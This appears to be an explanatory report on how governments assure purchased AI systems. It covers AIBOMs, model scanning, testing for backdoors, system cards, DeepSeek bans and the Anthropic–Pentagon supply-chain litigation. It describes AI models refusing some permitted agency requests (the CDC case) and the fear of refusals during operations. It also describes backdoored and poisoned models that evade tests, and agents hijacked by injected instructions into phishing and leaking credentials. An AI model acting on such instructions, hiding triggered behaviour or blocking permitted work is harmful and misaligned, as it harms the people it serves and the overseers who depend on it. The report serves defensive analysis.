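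The same team also used AIBOMs to rebuild software at four separate sites. The rebuilt software matched the original with 98.7% fidelity, and three of the four sites reproduced the packaged software bit for bit. An agency could rebuild a contractor's system this way to confirm that it consists of the parts on the list. The remaining differences came from operating system libraries that the original record had left out. Automatic records can therefore have gaps too, which an agency may find only when it tries to rebuild the system.

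### Scanning for malware and known flaws

Some malware scanners now specialise in model files and search for malicious instructions or program fragments hidden among the weights. A clean result means the scanner found nothing it recognises, so malware hidden by a new method could still be present. It is also no evidence against a backdoor.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends these tools but warns that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify", and tells users to assess a tool before relying on it. The benefits agency's contractor could do this by using several known methods to hide harmless test programs in copies of a model, then counting how many the scanner finds. The result would still cover only the methods the contractor thought of.

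Vulnerability scanners compare a list of components with public databases of known flaws. Radanliev and colleagues tested one on 17 data-analysis workflows containing 6,520 software components, and it matched 181 distinct vulnerabilities to them. Of its alerts, 96.2% were correct (its precision), and it found 91.4% of the known flaws that were present (its recall). At those rates, a scanner checking systems with 1,000 genuine matches would produce 914 correct alerts and about 36 false ones, and would miss 86 matches.

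The misses came mainly from unrecorded components and uncertain version numbers, so a poor AIBOM makes the scan less reliable. The test took place under controlled conditions, so an agency with old systems and patchy records should probably expect worse results.

A correct alert may also be unimportant, because a flaw may be impossible to exploit if the system never uses the part of the library that contains it. In *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (2026), the same group combined component lists with records of what the software did when it ran. In synthetic workloads with about 10,000 component entries, this cut false alarms by up to 42% compared with matching the lists alone. The researchers present this as evidence that the method is feasible and don't claim the same accuracy for real systems.

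All of these rates are for known flaws in ordinary software, so the agency can't use them to estimate how often a scanner would catch a malicious model file, let alone how often a test would catch a backdoor. A vulnerability database also doesn't help against a new attack. No database could have listed the malicious LiteLLM versions before somebody found and reported them.

### Testing the model's behaviour

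The agency also has to test the model. The simplest acceptance test is to have it write letters for a random sample of past claims and ask experienced caseworkers to mark the letters.

Suppose the agency tests 300 claims and finds no serious error in the resulting letters. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for claims like those in its sample. An office that sends 5,000 letters a week might still send up to 50 with serious errors if nobody corrected them.

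The same test is almost useless against a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the model mishandles claims that mention one employer, and that employer appears in one claim in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including such a claim. The agency would have to test around 30,000 claims for a 95% chance of including one. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in no claim until the attacker submits it, no sample of past claims will contain it.

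The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned passed normal tests for the same reason. A tester can improve the odds of catching such poisoning by varying names, employers and wording, or by hiring people to attack the system. These methods cover more inputs, but they still depend on someone trying the right one.

The test letters need protection as well. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is poisoned. If the benefits agency took its reference answers from the same archive that an attacker had altered, it would mark the attacker's preferred response as correct. It should choose the test claims separately, have caseworkers confirm the answers and keep them from the developer, who might adjust the model to fit them.

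An agency can also run several models on the same claims and compare their answers. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using models trained on different data, since a compromised one may give noticeably different answers. This takes more computing power and staff time, and the directorate accepts that it may be impractical for lower-risk systems. It is also less reliable when an agency buys its models, because two developers may have copied the same poisoned pages from the web.

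The guidance also recommends changing a model before use by removing some of its weights, compressing it or fine-tuning it. This can break up hidden malware and reduce some poisoning. The 2026 experiments only partly support this advice, because further clean training did not always remove a backdoor. Changing the weights also changes the file's hash, so the agency could no longer use the hash to check its file against the developer's and would have to test the new version from the beginning.

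Since no acceptance test can cover everything, the agency has to keep checking the assistant after it goes live. Its caseworkers already correct every draft. If the contractor logs those corrections, a sudden cluster of odd letters about one employer may reveal a problem that the first 300 letters did not.

### The register of approved versions

All this work applies to one version of the model. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to keep a register of the versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to repeat the process before using a new one. For each version, the benefits agency might record the hash, the AIBOM, the test results and the name of the official who approved it. The contractor's system could then calculate the model's hash at every start-up and refuse to run any model not on the register.

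If that check passes, the agency is using the model it tested. The register adds no new evidence that the model is safe, since a model with an undetected backdoor would still match its entry. The check also misses changes elsewhere in the system. A new retrieval program or a change to the model's standing instructions can alter the letters without changing the weights or their hash. The agency should approve the system as a whole and test it again when any part changes.

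Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has built a system of this sort called Bailo. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) reports that Bailo keeps each model's documentation in a central repository and requires a technical review and a policy review. The policy review matters because a model can pass every technical test and still be unlawful or wrong for the job.

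### The Turing Institute's system card

In a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Powell and Oswald set out to help national security bodies decide whether to use AI built by other organisations. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Their main proposal is a system card, a structured document in which the customer and the supplier gather the evidence about a whole AI system.

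Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a single model. Powell and Oswald found that these cards often leave out safeguards and risks in the wider system, and that suppliers tend to mix evidence with sales claims. One government interviewee complained that "it is possible for people to just write down an opinion".

The proposed card has six parts: a summary, the system's purpose and legal basis, its supply chain, its performance and security, ethical considerations, and plans for later review. Ideally, the supplier helps complete three of these parts. The people who fill in the card should not also judge it.

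The supply chain part of the card lists the organisation that carried out each stage of the work, from design to deployment, and a contact there. It also records where the data, models, hardware and computing power came from and how the supplier combined them. Supporting evidence may include reports from government visits to the supplier's premises or an assessment of whether its other customers raise security concerns. For security, the card includes evidence such as the results of simulated attacks and compliance with recognised standards, and any remaining risks.

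For the benefits agency, a card like this would add context that the AIBOM lacks. An AIBOM might record that the model scored 388 out of 400, while the card would have to explain who chose the test, why it suited benefits letters and whether results differed between groups of claimants. The card would also take more work, because someone has to read and understand the evidence. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can turn into a rubber stamp that gives decision-makers false confidence. They also say the security part needs more research, so it is the least settled part of the design.

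The UK government has since added the proposal to its online portfolio of AI assurance techniques. The entry, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, explains the card and acknowledges that it requires considerable expertise and staff time. It names no organisation that has used the card on a real system. The listing makes the proposal easier for other agencies to find but does not show that the card works.

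### When a supplier will not disclose its training data

One objection to much of this is that developers of closed models, whose weights customers can't download, won't reveal what they trained them on, and this is largely true. Powell and Oswald's interviewees described companies that withheld information to protect trade secrets or because they worried about copyright, and one government official called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with AI from third parties. The Alan Turing Institute lists the same reluctance among the limitations of its card. Publishers of open-weight models don't reliably disclose more, since few of the AIBOMs in Erfan and colleagues' study named a dataset.

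But full disclosure would improve security less than the objection assumes. A benefits agency that received all the training data for the largest model in the 250-document experiment would have no realistic chance of finding the poisoned documents. A list of sources would help more with other questions, such as whether the data included people's medical records. To assess the risk of poisoning, the agency would learn more by asking the developer how it chooses and filters its data, who can change the data, and what tests it runs for hidden behaviour.

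A contract can require the supplier to answer those questions, submit to audits, report incidents and announce new versions. These terms give the agency some recourse if the answers turn out to be false, but they don't detect backdoors. They can also be hard to get. Powell and Oswald observe that suppliers often have a good deal of bargaining power, and a single benefits office negotiating with a large AI company will have less than a whole government buying together.

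Outside evaluators can help where a supplier will show material to a few trusted people but not to every customer. Powell and Oswald suggest that at least one person at the supplier should have a security clearance, so that the supplier and the agency can discuss sensitive uses openly. They also recommend that government centres of AI expertise, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute (as it was then called), support national security departments that lack the skills to judge the evidence themselves. An evaluator with access to the developer's records could confirm that its data controls exist and report the conclusion without publishing the data. Evaluators who test the model's behaviour can, like any other tester, miss behaviour that only a rare trigger causes, and their findings apply only to the version they tested.

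If the developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers, the agency never receives a file, so it can't calculate a hash, scan the weights or stop the developer from replacing the model under the same name. The register then contains only the version number the supplier provides. The agency can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and it can run the same test letters every week. A sharp change in the error rate would suggest that the developer had altered something, though a small change could go unnoticed.

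If a supplier refuses to provide evidence, Powell and Oswald advise filling in as much of the card as possible and then deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The benefits agency might reasonably accept that risk for an assistant if a caseworker reads every draft. It would have a much weaker case for using the same model, on the same evidence, to stop people's payments automatically.

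## Which suppliers may a government exclude?

An agency that isn't satisfied with a supplier's evidence can buy from someone else. A ban makes that decision for the agency and may also apply to its contractors. Governments have justified bans on three grounds: a hostile foreign state could control the supplier, the product is technically insecure, or the supplier could limit how the government uses the product.

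A government needs different evidence for each ground for exclusion. An agency can't tell from a company's ownership whether its model resists attack, and a model that passes every test may still come with terms the government won't accept. The restrictions on Chinese models are based on foreign control and poor security. The US military's exclusion of Anthropic, which led to two conflicting court rulings in 2026, is based on Anthropic's limits on how its models may be used.

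### DeepSeek and foreign control

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot app and the open weights of R1, the model behind it. On 4 February the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued a direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework. It required federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and mobile devices, and to stop anyone installing or using them there. The department was concerned that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data and that a foreign government could order the company to hand it over. The direction did not stop private citizens from using the app.

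In the same few days, Taiwan barred its public bodies from using DeepSeek, and the governor of Texas banned it from state devices. Italy's data protection authority also ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, which affected the public as well as officials.

In the United States, the annual defence act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent fund, High Flyer, out of its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would place similar restrictions on civilian agencies. A federal council would list AI made by companies that foreign adversaries control, and agencies could not buy or use listed AI without an exception, for example for research.

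In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. That is a good reason to decide early whether to exclude them, but wide use of a model isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with it.

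### The app and the downloaded weights

A caseworker who pastes a claimant's letter into DeepSeek's app sends it to the company's servers in China. Chinese authorities could then demand the letter under Chinese law, and the caseworker and the agency might not find out. Testing the model cannot remove this risk, because the risk comes from where the data is sent.

If the benefits agency's contractor downloads the weights and runs them on a machine with no internet connection, the letter stays on that machine. DeepSeek can't read it, switch off the model or replace the model with another version. The agency still has to worry about a backdoor, slanted answers and how easily a stranger's text can mislead the model. Data protection is therefore a much stronger reason to ban the app than to ban the weights. A ban on the weights has to rest on how the model behaves or on distrust of its maker.

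The Australian direction doesn't draw this line. "Products" is broad enough to cover downloaded weights, and a security officer would be wise to assume it does. A single rule is easier to enforce across many agencies, some of which could not reliably isolate a model. But it also stops a competent agency from using weights on an isolated machine, where the department's stated concern about data would hardly apply.

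### The US government's tests

*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers, so the results cover the models but not how DeepSeek's app handles data.

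To test for agent hijacking, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and placed malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Some sent phishing emails or gave away login credentials. In another test, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording a request to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

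The hijacking result matters most to an agency that wants an AI agent to read letters from the public. The jailbreak result matters less to a benefits office whose authorised caseworkers do not want to make malicious requests. Neither result depends on DeepSeek being Chinese. A careless developer in any country could release a model that is easy to hijack, and a later Chinese model could do better. The models in the study are also well over a year old, and their successors need separate tests.

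Critics objected to how officials presented the results. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or hidden transfer of data, and that its report did not clearly distinguish using DeepSeek's service from running its weights. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had introduced the study by warning that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a much broader conclusion than a comparison of seven models can support. But CAISI's tests could not have ruled out a backdoor. CAISI did measure a weakness against hijacking, and that result holds whatever its motives were.

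### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic is an American company that the Pentagon had already vetted. The fullest account of the dispute is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judgment of 27 August by a federal district court in northern California. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

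Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, had a looser usage policy than the commercial product and could support foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Throughout this time, the policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for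 AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

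In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March.

### Two designations under two laws

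Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 out of concern about attacks through the Pentagon's technology suppliers. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit appeals court set out that statute's definition of supply chain risk in its ruling of 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

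| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| For what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
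| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, more broadly |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 4713 also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the decision. The agency head may postpone that step if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

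Which law the government uses also affects contractors. In *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, the law firm A&O Shearman explains that the government accepted a narrow reading of section 3252 in court, which would still let a contractor with a general licence for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, use it to write software for a military system. Section 4713 may prohibit that. A standard clause that implements section 4713 requires contractors to make reasonable inquiries into their own use of an excluded product, report any use within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten.

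### The Pentagon's case

The official rationale appears in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also negotiated with Anthropic. Michael argued that terms stricter than the law would give a company an "operational veto" over the military. He added that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, so the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" from a supplier it no longer trusted.

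The Pentagon gave several reasons for that distrust. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the ruling at length, reports that press accounts in the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". The government also cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

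Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic suggested that the contractor episode was a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The memorandum also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", a complaint that later became important evidence against the government.

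The underlying concern is still serious. A commander who depends on a model needs to know whether it will carry out a lawful order, and a refusal during an operation does the same damage whether it comes from malice, principle or a training error. Buying a different model would address part of the problem, but the Pentagon also argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of products its contractors supply.

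### The judgment for Anthropic

In March, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, blocked the section 3252 designation and both social media orders while the case went on. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin first considered what Anthropic could technically do. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only updates.

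The remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin pointed out that many defence suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having publicly disagreed with the Pentagon. She read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", so a company could not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards in the law. The record repeated the law's phrase about less intrusive measures without discussing any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for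 its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. She also concluded that it had denied the company the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment required.

The judgment did not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin repeatedly said the Pentagon could choose another supplier by lawful means. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

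Lin noted that the government had offered nothing to counter the evidence that its tests would catch vulnerabilities introduced by Anthropic. This reasoning is stronger legally than technically. A court has to decide on the evidence before it, but Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so a supplier that wanted to hide a backdoor in an update might well succeed. This supports the Pentagon's general worry about updates but gives no reason to worry more about Anthropic than about any other supplier of a closed model.

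### The decision for the Pentagon

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The outcome depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an industry association's analysis, reports that the majority instead took the word to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model's design to deny its use. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition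 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The D.C. Circuit therefore relied on different facts from those that mattered in California. It cited Anthropic's account of how it builds restrictions into Claude through training, including on a written constitution of principles. It noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. When Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

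The opinion blurs two kinds of limit. The prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contract terms, and the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The restrictions trained into Claude work without any contract. If the Pentagon had got the clause it wanted, Claude would still have come with refusals chosen by Anthropic, just as any rival's model would have come with refusals chosen by its own developer. The majority thought it was enough that the contract dispute gave the Pentagon a reason to fear that Claude's refusals might one day match Anthropic's policy.

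The majority also accepted the Pentagon's argument that checking every use of Claude by every main contractor would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty", so Hegseth could reject milder measures and exclude the company outright. It found that any failure to give notice before the exclusion was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and confirmed the decision on 3 June. On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

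### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about what section 4713 covers. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read it as referring to similar conduct. On this view the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

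Henderson also argued that almost any supplier with an enforceable restriction on its product would fit the majority's definition if the Pentagon found the restriction unreasonable. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb in the list, and a person can extract data without malice, which favours the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" naturally suggests acts like those listed before it, and an openly stated licence term would be out of place in a list that starts with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. CCIA shares Henderson's concern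 about contractors, but it is not neutral, having joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

### How the courts reached opposite results

Much of the conflict comes from the statutes' different definitions. It is hard to describe a domestic company that argues in public as "an adversary", the term in section 3252, but the company is certainly covered by "any person", the term in the other statute. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition. Both readings can therefore be right, and the same conduct could be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other.

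The courts were also reviewing different acts. Lin reviewed the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. The Pentagon needed neither measure to protect its own systems, and their language about "arrogance" and a "radical left" company was strong evidence of a wish to punish. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, which the Pentagon had reconsidered and confirmed by the time the court ruled.

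The constitutional disagreement is harder to explain, because both designations date from 3 March and grew out of the same dispute. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the cause was the refused contract term. Lin emphasized that the same restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that talk of a designation began only after the argument became public. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon's judgment on national security.

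Lin and the D.C. Circuit panel also disagreed about urgency. The panel held that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". That decision required the government to give a company notice and a chance to reply before listing it, unless the government could show a particular need for speed. Lin saw no such need in Anthropic's case.

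### After the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported after the August judgment that the government was likely to appeal.

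The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the win in California did not return Claude to the Pentagon's supply chain. The D.C. Circuit's reading could matter beyond the military, because the heads of civilian agencies can also use section 4713 and no other court can review what they do under it. If the benefits agency in the earlier example were a US federal body, its head could in principle exclude a model whose developer had trained it to refuse certain tasks, but would still have to make the written findings on national security. That would be difficult for software that drafts benefits letters.

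### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a system off

While both cases were pending, President Trump made the Pentagon's concern general policy for military and intelligence AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role.

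Section 2(c) requires these bodies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which their personnel depend, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A Fudan University summary of the memorandum cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links the clause directly to the Anthropic dispute.

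The test is what a supplier could do, regardless of its intentions. This avoids the argument about motive that divided the D.C. Circuit, but the standard is hard to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off. A contract can forbid that and set a penalty, but the company would still be able to do it. To remove that ability, an agency would need a copy of the weights on machines the supplier can't reach. According to Lin, the Pentagon's copies of Claude already met much of this standard, since Anthropic could not alter or disable them after delivery.

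The wording leaves it unclear whether government approval applies only to modifications or to the whole list. If it applies only to modifications, a supplier could never keep the ability to disable a system, even for an emergency that both sides had agreed on in advance. The section also does not replace a check on where a model came from, since downloaded DeepSeek weights on a sealed government machine would satisfy the rule about disabling better than an American model in its developer's cloud.

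Section 3(b) requires the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to order an end to existing contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The rule covers subcontractors and applies as far as the law permits. An agency may terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract and can leave it liable for the cost of a replacement. The agency may also terminate for convenience, which requires no fault and normally means paying for work already done.

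Lawyers at the firm Crowell read this rule as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026), *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). That is a likely use of the rule, but a single refusal to accept a clause would not obviously amount to a repeated pattern. Section 2 also prohibits embedding ideological bias in AI and using AI for unlawful surveillance, so a supplier could in theory lose its contracts over either.

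Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year when they need a supplier for national security, for instance to test a model or share intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days and can't delegate the task. The memorandum gives suppliers no new right to sue, so a company that loses work under section 3(b) would have to rely on its contract, existing statutes or the Constitution.

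## Who controls AI that a contractor hosts?

In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin accepted that the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down the copies of Claude that the Pentagon had deployed. Few agencies are that independent of their supplier. If the benefits agency rents its assistant as an online service, staff outside the agency hold the administrator accounts, and the agency's control depends on where the model runs and on the terms of the contract.

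### Three places to run a model

The simplest arrangement is to call the developer's own service over the internet. The agency's program sends a prompt containing the claimant's documents, and the developer's computers return a draft. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the server normally has to decrypt it before the model can use it. In a government-approved cloud, the model runs on computers whose security a government programme has assessed, often in a region reserved for public bodies. The agency can also load the model's weights onto its own machines and keep those machines off the internet.

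| | Developer's own service | Approved cloud run by another company | Agency's isolated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts? | The developer, and any subcontractor it lets in | The cloud company's privileged administrators, unless technical controls stop them; the developer only if the contract allows it | The agency's administrators |
| Who can change the model? | The developer, at any time unless the contract fixes a version | The cloud company, using versions the developer releases | The agency, by bringing in a new file |
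| Who can read the logs? | The developer; the agency gets what the developer provides | The cloud company and the agency, each for its own part | The agency |
| Who can switch it off? | The developer or the agency | The cloud company or the agency; the developer can also retire a version | The agency |

Government approval doesn't by itself change who operates an AI service. OpenAI obtained approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, so an agency that uses it gets a service whose security has been assessed, but OpenAI still operates it. By contrast, Amazon hosts Anthropic's models in the part of its cloud reserved for US government work, which puts a cloud company between the agency and the developer.

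Using isolated machines gives the agency the most control, but it also requires the most work. The agency's own staff must install security updates, replace broken hardware and carry in new versions of the model. If it hires a contractor to do this, the contractor's engineers will have access to the machines. Many developers of closed models won't hand over the weights to run on isolated machines.

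### FedRAMP and the defence impact levels

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets US agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. Its three main levels, Low, Moderate and High, correspond to how much harm a breach would do. On the traditional route, the provider documents its security controls, including those for encryption, staff access, logging and patching, and an accredited independent assessor tests them. A sponsoring agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Afterwards, the provider reports on vulnerabilities every month, and an assessor tests the service again each year.

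FedRAMP (2025) said its final review was meant to give agencies the information they need to make decisions about risk, not to remove all risk. The benefits agency would still have to decide whether an authorised service was secure enough for medical evidence.

FedRAMP has been replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks under a programme called 20x. In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to AI chatbots. According to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies and houses FedRAMP, a service qualified if it had demand from within the government, a place on a government-wide purchasing schedule and the ability to meet the pilot requirements within two months. The first service on the priority list was ChatGPT Enterprise, which was due to finish the process at the Low level by early November.

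That date evidently slipped. GSA's *AI in action* (2025), published on 31 December, still listed the first three Low authorisations for prioritised AI services as expected in January 2026. It also announced that AI providers would no longer need a sponsoring agency to enter the process. This removes a long-standing bottleneck, but it also means providers can enter without an early customer that has a reason to read the evidence closely. Meanwhile, FedRAMP (2025) had begun a second pilot phase with new requirements for ongoing authorisation, and expected it to last until the end of March. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached Moderate authorisation.

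The FedRAMP assessment mainly covers the service that hosts the model rather than the model itself. Authorisation is evidence that the provider restricts its administrators' access and patches its servers, but it doesn't show that the training data is free of poisoning or that the model will ignore a malicious instruction in a claimant's letter. The assessment also excludes the agency's own settings, so an agency can connect an authorised chatbot to the wrong folder and expose everything in it.

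The Pentagon adds its own scale of impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants a provisional authorisation, and the military body that wants the service then makes its own decision. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to SECRET. Precision Federal's *FedRAMP 20x*, a vendor's guide, lists Claude and several other models at Levels 4 and 5 in Amazon's government regions, but notes that new versions arrive there weeks to months after their commercial release. Agencies using the approved cloud therefore wait longer for better models, which may also be harder to hijack.

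### Australia's Hosting Certification Framework

Australia's equivalent puts more weight on who owns the host. Cybernion's *IRAP and the Hosting Certification Framework*, a consultancy's guide, explains that certified services must host all sensitive government data, whole-of-government systems and systems classified PROTECTED. The requirement has applied to new contracts and extensions since 30 June 2022, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Framework overview*.

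A provider with the highest certification, Strategic, lets the government specify conditions on its ownership and control. A provider at the next level, Assured, faces financial penalties if it changes its ownership, control or operations in a way that could increase the risk to its government customers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Government Customers* anticipates that most federal bodies may seek Strategic hosting. Strategic hosting seems sensible for an AI system full of case files, since a penalty would help pay to move the system but wouldn't prevent a provider's sale to an unwelcome owner.

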